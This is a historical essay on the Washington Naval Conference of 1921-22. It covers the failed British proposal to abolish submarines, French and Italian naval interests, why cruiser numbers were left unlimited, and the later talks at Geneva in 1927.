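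A submarine's tonnage depended heavily on whether it was measured on the surface or submerged. French boats of the wartime *Brumaire* class displaced about 400 tons on the surface and 550 submerged. This difference probably explains why Hughes gave France 42,850 tons on 22 December but only 31,391 two days later, when he suggested that France keep the submarines it had. The first total is 1.37 times the second, which is nearly the same ratio as for the *Brumaire* boats. The gap in the American figures more likely comes from a disagreement over which unfinished boats to count.

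France and Japan had almost equal submarine totals when measured by surface tonnage, so the newspaper estimate that put France well ahead was misleading. But France had finished all its boats, while Japan had finished less than a third of its tonnage. France therefore had about three times as much submarine tonnage ready for use.

### The British case

Lee began by pointing out that Hughes's limits in the American plan would let navies add submarines, even though the conference had met to reduce navies. By his figures, the United States could build another 6,500 tons of submarines, Britain 9,500 and Japan 21,800. He said the submarine was the only type of warship whose numbers the conference was being asked to let grow.

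He then argued that the war had shown submarines to be poor weapons against other warships. Germany had used 375 of them and lost 203. They had sunk a few obsolete ships early on but had not harmed the Grand Fleet, Britain's main battle fleet, or stopped British light cruisers from sweeping the North Sea. They had not stopped armies from crossing the sea either. About 15 million troops had crossed the English Channel, and the only men lost to submarines were aboard hospital ships. American troops had also crossed the Atlantic. Navies had also become much better at finding and destroying submarines since 1914.

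Merchant ships were far more vulnerable. Lee said that German submarines had sunk 12 million tons of shipping and drowned more than 20,000 civilians. Food had been the British government's greatest worry during the war. Lee did not trust a limit on numbers, because even a small peacetime fleet would produce trained crews, and a government could quickly increase their number once war began. A British spokesman told reporters that evening that rules would fail too, since no desperate country would respect them. Germany had used gas and bombarded undefended towns although earlier rules forbade both.

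Lee rejected the argument that submarines were a cheap defence, saying they were cheap only for the attacker. He claimed that Germany had never had more than nine or ten at sea at once, while Britain had kept an average of 3,000 vessels at work against them. (His German figure is much too low for 1917, the height of the campaign, but the defenders did need far more ships than the attackers.) Britain wanted many small ships largely because of the submarine threat, so Lee offered the Americans practically full acceptance of Hughes's plan if submarines were abolished.

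### The French answer

Albert Sarraut, the minister of colonies, led the French delegation after Briand and Viviani went home. He replied that Germany's conduct was a reason to condemn Germany, not the submarine. He argued that a country without a large battle fleet needed submarines to protect its independence, and France had just accepted a small battle fleet. He said France also needed large, long-range boats to defend its distant colonies, and that large boats were more humane because they had room to rescue the crews of ships they sank.

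Admiral Ferdinand de Bon, the chief French naval expert, gave the fuller answer on 23 December, which the Press Association's *Submarines*, a separate cable with the same title, reported at length. He denied that submarines were useless against warships, since both France and Italy had lost battleships and cruisers to them. He said that Germany could not have protected its coasts or laid its mines without submarines, that submarines had hampered the Allied ships trying to bombard the shore at the Dardanelles, and that they were useful as scouts. He said navies would learn to deal with submarines, as they had with torpedo boats, small fast craft that people had once expected to drive big ships from the sea.

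A 1920 study by the French naval officer Raoul Castex, partly reprinted in *Les larmes de nos souverains* (Boulard, Bouzoumita and colleagues, 2014), named eight large Allied warships lost in the Mediterranean, including the French battleship *Danton* and the British *Triumph* and *Majestic*. But Castex blamed most of these losses on poor handling or faulty tactics, and noted that most large ships had crossed the Mediterranean unharmed. Lee had concentrated on the North Sea, where his evidence was best. The examples suggest that submarines were dangerous to old, slow or careless warships, but much less dangerous to a fast fleet with a destroyer screen.

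De Bon then helped the British case by admitting that submarines, under proper rules, could be very effective against merchant ships, especially for a country without a powerful navy. Navies had always attacked enemy trade, he said, and in an extreme case this might force an enemy to yield. He thought any country wanting a submarine force needed at least ninety boats of 1,000 tons each.

Balfour replied that the American advisers had assumed rules could keep submarines from destroying commerce, yet a French admiral was now describing commerce as their most important target. De Bon protested that he had never claimed a right to sink merchant ships after saving their crews. Balfour answered that nobody could expect submarines to routinely stop ships and put men aboard to sail them to port, as the traditional rules required. Balfour had the stronger argument, because a submarine's small crew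 could not spare many men for captured ships, so a commander who obeyed the rules would have captured very little.

Balfour was less persuasive about French interests. He said that France had little to fear at sea because it was almost self-supporting and could trade across its land frontiers. During the war, Britain had supplied 3,676 small craft to fight submarines, compared with 257 from France and 288 from Italy. Balfour argued that France would depend on British help again in another such war, and that French submarines were making that help more expensive. On 24 December he asked what danger the French submarine fleet was meant to guard against. Sarraut answered that France needed it to protect troop transports and lines of communication, not to attack its neighbours.

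### What France wanted submarines for

French naval plans from before the conference largely support Sarraut's account, although the planners worried most about Italy. Joel Blatt's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer traces these plans from a 1919 paper in which Admiral Ronarc'h, the chief of the naval staff, named Italy, Germany or both together as the most probable enemy. Italy had been France's ally a year earlier, but the French staff believed it wanted to dominate the Mediterranean, and Germany had very little navy left.

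By September 1920 the French naval staff had drawn up a building programme in response to its worries. The navy's main task was to defend France, North Africa and the sea between them. France had a smaller population than Germany and counted on bringing large numbers of colonial soldiers across the Mediterranean in another war, and Italy lay beside the route. The Mediterranean was also the way to the rest of the empire and to the oil that French officials hoped to obtain from the Middle East. One member of the parliamentary navy committee worried that Italian ships hidden behind islands might come out and cut off the tankers.

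The planners drew up a "Normal Programme", which would have made France stronger than Italy in the Mediterranean and stronger than Germany in the North Sea, but concluded that it cost too much. Their cheaper "Minimum Programme" concentrated on Italy. France already had 25 per cent more battleship strength than Italy, but the staff thought it had too few cruisers. The planners therefore saw "no urgent necessity" to build the largest ships and gave priority to lighter ones. They decided this more than a year before Hughes asked France to accept a limit on battleships.

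Financial concerns pushed France in the same direction. The finance committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, questioned whether France needed any new ships. One deputy asked the navy which power it feared, and others suggested negotiating with Italy. In 1921 the navy minister, Gabriel Guist'hau, told the navy committee that it would be madness to compete with Britain, the United States and Japan in building large ships. He wanted France to concentrate on commanding the Mediterranean.

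Some of the French demand for submarines came from politicians. Count Gustave de Kerguézec, who sat on the navy and finance committees, believed battleships were out of date and submarines were the key to French independence. He worked to add more submarines to the navy's proposals. Admiral Grasset, chief of the naval staff in 1921, said he would accept the extra boats if parliament wanted the navy to fight Germany and Italy at the same time, which suggests the navy's own plans called for fewer.

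The rivalry with Italy also made abolition worse for France than a limit. Italy wanted equality with France in every class of ship. Briand had conceded it for battleships because his naval adviser thought this harmless, provided the lighter ships remained open. For lighter ships and submarines, the French wanted a limit so high that Italy could not afford to reach it. The naval staff explained this in a paper for the national defence council, which met on 26 December, and thought 90,000 tons of submarines would probably be high enough. Abolition would have left both countries with no submarines, giving Italy the equality that France was trying to avoid.

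The 90,000 tons France demanded was nearly three times what it had. Paul Doumer, the finance minister, asked at the same meeting whether the navy really intended to build so much. His question implies that the government had not yet decided how much of the tonnage it meant to build and how much it wanted only to stay ahead of Italy on paper.

British suspicions did have some basis. De Bon's instructions for Washington included a contingency plan for a war between Britain and the United States. Under this plan, France might lean towards the Americans, which would require enough light ships and submarines to tip the balance against Britain. Blatt treats this as one of several contingencies and thinks it strayed from the navy's more practical planning. It had little chance of becoming policy, because the expected quarrel between Britain and the United States did not arise at the conference.

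### Was France the only obstacle?

France led the opposition. Its delegates spoke longest, refused both abolition and a reduction, and asked for the most tonnage relative to their existing fleet. Later accounts blamed France alone. A 1927 U.S. Naval Institute article called this an old and unfair story, because Italy, Japan and to some extent the United States had also opposed abolition.

Italy's case resembled France's. Senator Carlo Schanzer, the head of the Italian delegation, said on 22 December that his experts considered submarines indispensable for defending coasts and communications, and that he had no authority to support a ban. Balfour tried hardest to persuade the Italians. Italy imported much of its coal and food by sea, and he warned that each of its five maritime neighbours could blockade it with submarines alone. Schanzer did not change his position, and his experts still disagreed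 with the British about the submarine's value in defence.

Masanao Hanihara, speaking for Japan, said that any weapon could become illegitimate if a country used it without restraint. He argued that an island country needed submarines because they were effective and relatively cheap. Japan wanted stricter international rules on their use, but Hanihara repeated on 24 December that the British arguments, though impressive, had not convinced his delegation.

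The American position was more awkward. On 22 December, Hughes withheld his own opinion and read out a report from the advisory committee, twenty-one men and women whom President Harding had appointed to keep the delegation informed of public opinion. Rear Admiral W. L. Rodgers, a member of the navy's General Board, had headed the subcommittee on submarines. The full committee had adopted the report unanimously on 1 December, three weeks before Lee spoke.

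The report condemned unlimited submarine warfare against merchant ships and recommended that submarines follow the same rules as surface ships. It argued strongly for keeping submarines, however, and held that one attacking a warship without warning was no worse than infantry in an ambush. Submarines could scout alone in distant waters, which mattered to a navy short of cruisers, and their constant threat could exhaust an enemy fleet before a battle. Keeping 100,000 tons of them ready would cost about $30 million a year. A large force might allow the United States to hold its outlying possessions and avoid losing many lives recapturing them. The committee also opposed any limit on the size of individual boats.

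Hughes told the meeting that he was reading this as the committee's advice and not as the opinion of the American government. But in its report to Harding on 9 February 1922, the American delegation wrote that it had presented the document as setting out "the position of their Government". These statements are hard to reconcile, and the simplest explanation is that Hughes did not want to oppose Britain openly when three other governments were already doing so. When he closed the debate on 24 December, he could praise the British arguments without risk, and he did so. He also spoke of growing American feeling against the submarine and promised to consider abolition seriously if it ever became feasible.

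The conference worked by agreement, so any of the five powers could have stopped a ban. If France had accepted Lee's offer, Italy might well have followed, since its main rival would then have had no submarines. Japan and the United States would still have wanted theirs, partly because of each other. Hughes could perhaps have overruled his naval advisers, as he had done over battleships, but he had shown no wish to do so over submarines. A ban therefore required France to change its mind, but that alone probably wouldn't have been enough.

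### The navies that were not in the room

Hughes also told the committee on 22 December that he could not take the same position on submarines as on capital ships, because submarines were cheaper and countries outside the conference could make them. Schanzer said the same for Italy. He thought five navies could not settle a question that concerned so many others, and he asked for a wider conference. The Italians also suggested meeting again if a small country began to build a threatening fleet or add to its submarines.

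Sarraut took up the point on 24 December. According to *Submarines Question*, a cable in the Manawatu Standard (1921), he said that France's fears concerned powers not represented at Washington. He did not name them, but French planners had written of a vengeful Germany and a hostile Soviet Russia. He asked whether the conference meant to deny submarines to smaller nations by force or by moral pressure. He argued that these nations could see others maintaining expensive fleets, and that even moral pressure would cause hostility. He too proposed a general conference of all countries interested in submarines.

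The British had only general answers. Lee said the powers could find a way to bring "Nemesis" to a country that kept building submarines. The British spokesman suggested to reporters that a group of nations might agree to jointly attack any power that broke the rules of war. Balfour hoped a unanimous condemnation by the five powers would carry moral weight with everyone else. None of these ideas was as precise as the export rules that the same governments wrote for battleships.

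Such rules would have done less to stop submarines, because six countries outside the five had yards that could build them. If the five had scrapped their submarines, the 94 that other countries owned in May 1921 would have been the only ones left.

An outside country could complicate even a limit on submarines. During the conference the Netherlands asked for submarine tonnage, apparently 45,000 tons. That was half of what Hughes had offered the United States, and more than France or Japan had. Roosevelt wrote that he "could foresee trouble at once" if the Dutch received it, because the Americans would have departed from their ratio and France would make difficulties. He recommended setting the request aside and keeping to the ratio among the three largest navies.

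The Dutch had good reason to care about the proposed ban, because their main concern was the East Indies, now Indonesia, which they feared they could not defend against Japan. In 1913 a state commission had recommended a permanent squadron there of five dreadnoughts, with supporting cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The plan stalled after that year's elections, and the Netherlands never built the dreadnoughts, but it could build submarines. Bootsma lists the ban among the questions in which the Dutch delegation was involved at Washington, although the delegation had no seat on the naval committee.

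The proposal failed because four of the five powers rejected it, and it would probably have failed even if no other country had owned a submarine. How far the absent countries contributed is harder to judge. Hughes, Schanzer and Sarraut all represented governments that wanted submarines anyway, so the objection about absent countries was convenient for them. A government that favoured abolition but feared outsiders could have proposed a ban that would take effect once the other submarine owners had joined, but none of the three did.

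Even so, the objection was sound. If the five powers had agreed, they would still have needed at least six more governments to make the ban complete, including a Russian government that the Americans did not recognise. Balfour used the same fact to argue for abolition, warning that permission to build submarines would greatly increase the number of states that could adopt an aggressive policy at sea. Sarraut took it as a reason why the great powers had no right to ban submarines.

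At Balfour's request, the committee recorded Britain's view that submarines were of little use for defence and inevitably led to inhumane acts, and that all nations should unite to forbid them. The delegates then turned to limits on submarine tonnage.

### The quarrel over Castex

The argument resumed on 30 December, when the committee was discussing rules for submarine warfare. Lee said Britain did not know what the French naval staff thought about using submarines, and asked France for reassurance. Castex's study of the German campaign had alarmed him. The Press Association's *Arms of France* appeared in New Zealand under headlines about a threat to Britain and an emphatic disavowal.

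Castex had certainly defended Germany, writing that it was fighting for its existence and was "absolutely justified" in using submarines against Allied shipping. He ridiculed the Allies for calling submarine crews pirates, and reminded readers that French naval writers of the previous century had come up with the idea of attacking trade with torpedoes. He even thought that sinking ships without individual warning was less unacceptable than it had first appeared, since Germany had announced a danger zone and told ships to stay out. Lee could fairly cite this as evidence that a French officer approved of the practices the new rules were supposed to forbid.

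Castex's chapter defending the German submarine campaign judged a past war and did not propose using submarines against Britain, so it was not fair evidence of a French plan to do so. Nor did he recommend copying Germany's strategy. His main criticism was that the Germans had sent their submarines out alone while their battle fleet stayed in port. German surface ships could have swept away the patrol vessels that protected Allied convoys, but they did not dare come out because the stronger British fleet was waiting for them. Castex concluded that battleships had played a large part in defeating the submarines, even when they seemed idle.

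He also thought that submarines were less dangerous to well-handled warships than most people imagined. He noted that the Grand Fleet had often gone to sea, moving fast and zigzagging behind its destroyers, and had lost very little. Lee might have quoted him on that point in support of the British case.

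## Why did the Washington treaty leave the number of cruisers unlimited?

The naval committee gave up on abolishing submarines on 24 December 1921, but it still had to deal with the rest of Hughes's plan for auxiliary craft, which set one limit for submarines and another for cruisers and destroyers together. By the evening of 28 December, neither limit had any chance of adoption. The delegates had argued almost entirely about submarines, but their failure to agree also left every signatory free to build as many cruisers as it liked.

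### The American offers on submarines

Hughes asked the countries that wanted submarines to state frankly the least they needed, according to a cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's online archive of old newspapers. He then replaced his original figures with lower ones. Amery gave both sets of figures to the House of Commons in an answer published by UK Parliament. The last column of the table shows how each delegation responded to the lower figures.

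| Country | First offer (tons) | Offer of 24 December (tons) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90,000 | 60,000 | Proposed it |
| British Empire | 90,000 | 60,000 | Accepted |
| Japan | 54,000 | 31,452 | Refused and asked for 54,000 |
| France | 31,500 | 31,391 | Consulted Paris, then asked for 90,000 |
| Italy | 31,500 | 21,000 | Would accept only equality with France |

The Americans added the first French and Italian figures after the conference opened. They evidently based these figures on the battleship ratio, since 31,500 is 35 per cent of 90,000, and 175,000 is 35 per cent of the 500,000 tons of capital ships that Hughes first proposed for the largest navies. France had accepted the battleship ratio on condition that it would not apply to smaller ships.

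Under the new offer, Japan, France and Italy would keep the submarines they had, and only the United States and Britain would make cuts. The United States could have met its limit without scrapping a finished boat, because nearly 41,000 of its 94,600 tons were still under construction. Britain would have had to scrap about 10,000 tons of finished submarines, but Balfour accepted at once. Gamble (1993), in *Decline of the Dreadnought*, a study of British policy at the conference, notes that Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the British navy, had advised his staff in Washington to seek a limit on total tonnage if abolition failed. Beatty thought a limit on the size of each boat would do little good, because France could base a large fleet of small ones near the English Channel.

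Hanihara replied that even 54,000 tons was a sacrifice for Japan, and that his country was too remote for its submarines to threaten anyone. Gamble suspects he was really defending the battleship ratio and would have settled for 36,000 tons against 60,000 for Britain and the United States. Italy asked for equality with France, but the offer would have given it 10,000 tons less. De Bon said that only fifteen or twenty of ninety submarines would be ready for action, and that a lower limit would amount to abolishing the French programme. He asked for time to consult Paris, and Hughes postponed the discussion until 28 December.

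On 19 December, Hughes privately told Balfour that he would like another solution, a single ceiling of about 40,000 tons for every country. The French navy's instructions before the conference had also favoured one maximum tonnage for all, low enough for France to reach with some sacrifice. But this would have given Italy equality with France at a level Italy might be able to afford, and Japan equality with the United States. At least two of the five navies would therefore have had strong reasons to object.

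### The French defence council

France settled its reply on 26 December at a meeting of the Conseil Supérieur de la Défense Nationale, a council of ministers and military chiefs. The council considered two figures, 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other light ships. Briand had already named both on 17 December as conditions for giving way on battleships. Officials in Paris later thought of lowering the second figure to 320,000 tons, but Briand rejected the idea.

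France's demand for light ships was as ambitious as its demand for submarines. The battleship ratio would have given France about 157,500 tons of cruisers and destroyers, but it asked for more than twice that. Hughes had proposed 270,000 tons for Japan, so the French demand would have made France the third naval power in light ships, although it had accepted a lower place in battleships.

Blatt's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer describes the council's discussion. Briand worried that if the conference broke up, Britain and the United States would press France over its war debts. Doumer, the finance minister, said that the country could not pay for both battleships and large numbers of smaller vessels, or for both a huge army and a huge navy. Guist'hau, the navy minister, called the two figures indispensable and their cost inevitable. Admiral Grasset remarked that being allowed 175,000 tons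 of capital ships did not oblige France to build them, and Guist'hau added that he would not "spend one centime" on them.

Briand said he regretted not knowing this earlier, because it would have made a trade easier. His delegates had spent the middle of December fighting for battleship tonnage that their own navy did not intend to use. They might instead have offered some of it in return for a generous allowance of cruisers and submarines.

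The British prime minister, Lloyd George, had been considering the opposite trade. On 27 November he suggested to Balfour that France and Italy might have more battleships if they virtually abolished submarines, or at least stopped building new ones. The French navy did not want more battleships, and under this trade it would have lost the submarines it did want.

The French cabinet confirmed the council's decision, and on 27 December it instructed the delegation not to yield on either figure, warning that parliament would otherwise refuse to ratify the treaty. The demand for light ships appears to have been 330,000 tons, the figure given in the minutes that Gamble quotes, the instructions that Blatt quotes and a newspaper report of the time. Douglas gives 350,000, and may have confused it with the 350,000 tons of battleships that France had claimed earlier in the month.

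Doumer had good reason to doubt the figures. According to Blatt, France built about 350,000 tons of warships of all types from 1924 to 1934. That was about 70,000 tons less than the 420,000 tons of light ships and submarines that it had told the conference were essential.

### From submarines to cruisers

Sarraut delivered the French answer on the morning of 28 December. He confirmed that France would accept 175,000 tons of capital ships and gave the two figures for smaller vessels. France had named a very high limit rather than refusing one altogether, and Briand was willing to let Italy have the same. The other governments could have written the French figures into the treaty, but they would have had to adjust everyone else's allowance.

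Hughes objected that submarines meant to defend a fleet should bear some relation to its size. If France had 90,000 tons of them, he said, Britain and the United States would need many more than they had planned, and every navy would need more ships to hunt them. The Gisborne Times (via Papers Past) reported that Balfour asked how a battle fleet of 175,000 tons could need 90,000 tons of submarines. He concluded that France meant them to destroy merchant ships, so Britain would keep its full right to build whatever auxiliary craft it thought necessary.

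Sarraut denied that France wanted to sink merchant ships or that its programme threatened any friend. The Spectator (1922) reported that he hinted France felt hurt because Britain, the United States and Japan had fixed its naval tonnage without considering its needs. Schanzer said the French decision worried Italy. Hanihara regretted the failure and said Japan still preferred the American limits to no limits at all.

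Balfour replied that Britain could not know in advance how many escorts and patrol vessels its trade would need, because the number depended on how many submarines an enemy built. Without a limit on submarines, any fixed limit on cruisers and other ships that protected trade might prove too low. Salmond gave the New Zealand government the same explanation, writing that once the proposal to abolish submarines failed, the British delegation found it impossible to accept any limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or other craft available against them.

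The British government had reached this position a month before Sarraut spoke. On 24 November Lloyd George warned Balfour that a war with France would require far more destroyers and small craft than the American plan allowed. Three days later he wrote that if France and Italy persisted in building submarines, Britain could not accept any limit on light cruisers, destroyers and similar ships.

Winston Churchill, then colonial secretary, repeated the instruction in a secret dispatch to Balfour at about the time Balfour began to argue for abolishing submarines. Churchill thought the other powers were unlikely to agree. If they did not, he wrote, Britain must insist on "absolute freedom in regard to the character and number of all vessels" below about 10,000 tons. He expected Balfour to hold to this even if it broke up the conference, unless the cabinet agreed otherwise. According to Douglas,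 the dispatch stayed secret until Churchill mentioned it in the House of Commons in 1930. Douglas concludes that any agreement beyond battleships depended on settling the submarine question.

On the evening of 27 December, before France had formally answered, Balfour wrote to Hughes that Britain still wanted submarines abolished and would welcome any reduction. But he added that "no mere diminution in their numbers" would free Britain from having to prepare against them, so it could not safely accept any limit on anti-submarine vessels. Even if Sarraut had accepted a limit of 31,391 tons of submarines the next morning, Britain would apparently have refused to limit the ships it used against them. Only abolition would have met Britain's condition, and four of the five powers had already rejected it.

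### Did Britain want more cruisers anyway?

Britain had asked for freedom to build cruisers before the quarrel with France. On 15 November, three days after Hughes presented his plan, Balfour accepted the battleship ratio but indicated that Britain wanted to limit only the battle fleet. Douglas describes the reply as a demand for complete freedom in cruisers and other auxiliary types. Balfour based his case more on geography than on French submarines. According to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, he contrasted the self-sufficient United States with Britain, which depended on food from overseas and never had more than seven weeks' supply.

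An equal limit would also have ended Britain's large lead over the United States in cruisers. Gamble lists this lead, along with two new battleships, among the few things Britain "salvaged" from the American proposals.

The submarine threat also justified less freedom than Britain claimed. Destroyers and small patrol vessels did most of the submarine hunting, while large cruisers were expensive and poorly suited to it. If submarines had been the only concern, the British could have proposed splitting Hughes's combined category to limit cruisers but not destroyers and patrol craft. Instead, Churchill demanded in his dispatch that there be no limits on any ship below the largest class.

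However, on 22 December Lee offered to accept practically the whole American plan, including its limit on cruisers and destroyers, if the powers abolished submarines. Blatt therefore treats the British refusal as a change of position, made because the British would not accept the French figures. Lloyd George's alarm about submarines was also real, and Gamble calls them the one naval threat he genuinely feared.

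Lee's offer is weak evidence, though, because he and his colleagues expected the others to reject abolition and so ran little risk of having to honor the offer. Britain would probably have resisted an equal limit on cruisers anyway. The French demand gave it a reason that was hard to dispute and spared it an open argument with the Americans about which country needed more cruisers.

The American attachment to the ratio also made a compromise harder. On 27 December Admiral William Pratt, one of Hughes's naval advisers, recommended setting the submarine question aside for a time and not raising cruisers or destroyers until it was settled. He warned that if Japan received tonnage outside the ratio as part of a concession to France, France might later make a similar claim. He offered to resign if the conference departed from the ratio.

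The delegates were more flexible about aircraft carriers. Under the battleship ratio, France and Italy would each have had 28,000 tons of carriers. On 30 December the Italians objected that this meant a single ship, with nothing to replace it during repairs. Lee wanted more carriers for Britain because there was no limit on submarines, and the French and Japanese also asked for higher figures. Hughes raised everyone's allowance to the totals that went into the treaty, and all five delegations agreed. In principle he could have settled the cruiser question the same way. But carriers were few and experimental, so a high limit gave everyone room to start. Britain already had a large cruiser fleet and wanted to keep its advantage, which the Americans were unlikely to write into a treaty based on equality.

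### The limits on each cruiser

On 28 December, Hughes proposed limiting future cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Lee agreed that cruisers needed an upper limit, since navies could otherwise build "capital ships in disguise" and leave them out of their battleship tonnage. De Bon questioned the tonnage limit because he thought a ship's guns determined its class. The committee kept both limits, which became Articles XI and XII in the treaty text given by Harding and Hughes.

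The limits therefore protected the agreement on battleships but did little to restrain cruisers, since a country could build as many ships as it wanted within them.

Ten thousand tons was already a familiar figure. The Treaty of Versailles had made it the maximum for new German warships, and Churchill used it in his dispatch before Hughes proposed it. Existing ships probably influenced the limits too. Britain's newest large cruisers, the *Hawkins* class, displaced a little under 10,000 tons and had 7.5-inch guns. A limit just above them was easy for Britain to accept, and no other country had to give up a modern cruiser. But most cruisers of the time were much smaller, so navies could build larger ones, and they soon built up to the limits.

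The five powers' only agreement on submarines was a separate treaty on how submarines could treat merchant ships, which never took effect because France did not ratify it. France ratified the naval treaty in 1923, but with a reservation that the ratios for capital ships and aircraft carriers did not reflect each country's maritime interests and could not be extended to other ships.

### The guarantee that nobody offered France

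Blatt concludes that arms negotiators should pay attention to countries other than the strongest and give more thought to weapons smaller than the largest. The record supports both points. Hughes had left France out of the first round of bargaining. When he turned to cruisers and submarines, he needed French agreement but had little to offer in return.

Blatt thinks Britain and the United States might have offered France security. In 1919 both had promised to defend France against a German attack, and in return France had agreed to let Germany keep the Rhineland, on France's eastern border. The U.S. Senate never approved the American guarantee, and the British one lapsed with it. Blatt argues that France would have faced a difficult choice if the two governments had renewed the promise at Washington, jointly and with no time limit, in exchange for limits on light ships and submarines.

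French behaviour gives his suggestion some support. In November Briand had told the conference that France needed a large army unless its wartime allies guaranteed its security. Lord Hardinge, the British ambassador in Paris, reported that the French were "desperately anxious for a British guarantee" and were insisting on submarines to have something to bargain with. Lloyd George discussed such an exchange with Briand in London in December and again at Cannes in January, but offered little.

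An American guarantee would have been hard to deliver because the Senate had already failed to approve one. A guarantee against Germany would also have done nothing about Italy, which worried French naval planners most. France might have accepted fewer submarines in return, but Balfour's letter of 27 December suggests that Britain would still have kept its freedom to build cruisers.

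## What happened when later talks took up cruisers and submarines?

The Washington treaty let its five signatories build as many cruisers as they liked, provided no ship exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches. Within five years the largest navies were building cruisers of exactly that size, and their governments were looking for a way to stop. The United States, Britain and Japan tried and failed to limit smaller warships at Geneva in 1927. They agreed on limits at London in 1930, but France and Italy refused to join the main ones.

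### Cruisers built to the limit

Cruisers had not seemed urgent in 1922. According to Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, most navies had a surplus of small warships left over from the war, and their main difficulty was manning and maintaining them. By 1926 the picture had changed. Hall takes these figures from *Brassey's Naval Annual*, a British yearbook:

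| Country | Cruisers of all types, built and building | Total tonnage | 10,000-ton cruisers under construction | 10,000-ton cruisers authorised or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 63 | 380,670 | 11 | 2 |
| United States | 40 | 334,560 | 2 | 6 |
| Japan | 43 | 289,701 | 6 | 4 |

Between 1922 and 1927 Britain began thirteen cruisers of 10,000 tons and one of 8,300, all with 8-inch guns. The new ships were far larger than most of the old ones, since the average British cruiser in this table displaced about 6,000 tons. France and Italy eventually built seven 10,000-ton ships each.

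Designers had good reason to use every ton and inch the treaty allowed. The weight of a shell grows roughly with the cube of its width, so an 8-inch shell weighs about 2.4 times as much as a 6-inch one. A navy that built smaller cruisers had to expect its rivals to send bigger ones against them. The limit probably held sizes down, since the same rivalry might have produced even larger cruisers without a treaty, but it also gave every navy the same figure to aim for. By December 1926 the British navy, which had begun building more cruisers at the limit than any other, was considering a proposal to make future cruisers smaller and to apply the battleship ratio to those with 8-inch guns.

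In 1973, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on nuclear missiles, the political scientist Hedley Bull argued that the naval treaties' limits on big-gun warships had stimulated work on alternatives, particularly aircraft carriers and submarines. He thought something similar could happen if the two governments limited only intercontinental nuclear weapons. The historian Ernest May summarises Bull's argument in the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer. Costlow, writing for an American think tank a century after the Washington Conference, claims more broadly that arms control typically shifts competition into whatever an agreement doesn't control.

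Cruisers support this argument better than carriers or submarines do. Hall thinks that once the treaty had limited battleships and carriers, the United States could challenge British sea power only with smaller ships, especially cruisers. Carriers fit the argument less well because the treaty limited them too, though generously. Submarine fleets went in different directions. The 52,700-ton limit that Britain and the United States accepted in 1930 was well below what each had in 1922, counting boats under construction, but the same limit gave Japan room to grow. The battleship limits may have encouraged submarine building, but apparently only in navies that already had a strong use for submarines.

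### One total or a limit for each class

The League of Nations had meanwhile begun preparing for a general disarmament conference. Its Preparatory Commission, which first met in May 1926, had nineteen members: the ten countries then on the League's council, the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and six other European states. This gave Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Uruguay a say in naval limits that they had lacked at Washington.

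The commission soon divided over how to measure a navy. In March 1927 Britain proposed separate limits for nine classes of warship, including more than one class of cruiser and of submarine. France, with Italy's support, proposed a single limit on each navy's total tonnage, which the country could distribute among ships as it chose. The United States wanted limits by class, but not Britain's nine classes.

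The French method suited a country that wanted a different kind of navy from Britain's. France had accepted 175,000 tons of battleships at Washington, but its navy minister did not want to build them. If France could have moved that tonnage freely to other classes, half of it would have covered nearly all ninety of the 1,000-ton submarines that its naval staff wanted. The Washington limits on battleships would have remained, but a country did not have to use its full allowance. Under limits by class, France would first have had to persuade the other powers that it needed so many submarines, which it had failed to do in 1921.

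Italy wanted a single total for a similar reason. It was poorer than France and could not afford to match it in every kind of ship, but a single total would let it concentrate on the ships that mattered most in the Mediterranean. The Italians proposed that each country choose its own mixture of ships "to the best advantage of its national interest" but, as a safeguard, give six months' notice of the types it meant to build. The British naval writer Arthur Pollen, in an article that the U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings summarised in 1927, called this the only sound principle. He thought submarines were poor weapons, so a country that used its tonnage on them would only weaken itself. He believed the British and American navies opposed the idea because neither dared to be the first to give up submarines.

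Pollen's reasoning depended on his low opinion of submarines, which the *Proceedings* found specious. His reasoning also did not answer Balfour's 1921 objection that Britain could not decide how many escorts to build without knowing how many submarines it might face. Six months' notice was little help because a destroyer took longer to build.

Limits by class required all the governments to decide together which ships mattered, by agreeing on a list of classes and a figure for each, while a single total left that decision to each country. France proposed four classes as a compromise, but Britain refused because one of them still combined all surface warships below 10,000 tons, from large cruisers to small destroyers. The commission adjourned on 26 April 1927 without agreement.

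### Geneva, 1927

On 10 February 1927, President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to a smaller, separate naval conference. Congress was pressing him to build cruisers. It had restored the money for three that he had left out of his budget, and some members wanted ten more.

France declined. It replied that all the world's navies had a right to take part in limiting light vessels, according to a cable held by the National Library of New Zealand. Another cable, in Papers Past, explained that the French preferred the League's commission because small powers had seats on it. Sarraut had made much the same argument about submarines in 1921. The commission also suited France because most of its members were continental countries, and most of those wanted to discuss armies, navies and air forces together. Italy declined too, but indicated that it might come if the Americans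 accepted its equality with France as a basis for the talks. Hall writes that both governments later agreed to send observers, although the Gisborne Times' *France Dogmatic* (1927) reported in April that France had refused to do even that.

The conference opened at Geneva on 20 June with delegations from only the United States, Britain and Japan. The same three governments had settled the battleship ratio in 1921, and this time they did not have to satisfy France or Italy. The prospects seemed good. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the senior American naval officer at Geneva, had visited London in 1926 and come away believing that Admiral Beatty accepted the Washington ratios for every class of ship and that his only reservation was about Japan's share of cruisers.

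The American plan applied the ratio of 5:5:3 to each class. Britain and the United States would each have 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers, 200,000 to 250,000 tons of destroyers and 60,000 to 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan would have about 60 per cent as much. Japan proposed that each country stay at roughly its existing tonnage, counting ships under construction and taking account of those it had authorised.

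Britain started from the number of cruisers it thought it needed. For work with the battle fleet, the Admiralty allowed five cruisers for every three battleships, which gave Britain 25, the United States 25 and Japan 15. For protecting trade, it estimated the cargo each country had at sea on a single day and multiplied that by the distance travelled. On that measure Britain needed 45 more cruisers, the United States 22 and Japan 6, bringing the totals to 70, 47 and 21.

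The Admiralty treated its 45 trade-protection cruisers as a minimum, regardless of what other navies built. About twelve would be refitting or refuelling at any time, leaving one for every 2,500 miles of Britain's 80,000 miles of trade routes. Hall doubts that the threat justified this many, since the main danger to trade during the war had come from submarines, and the surface raiders that cruisers would have fought were mostly converted merchant ships.

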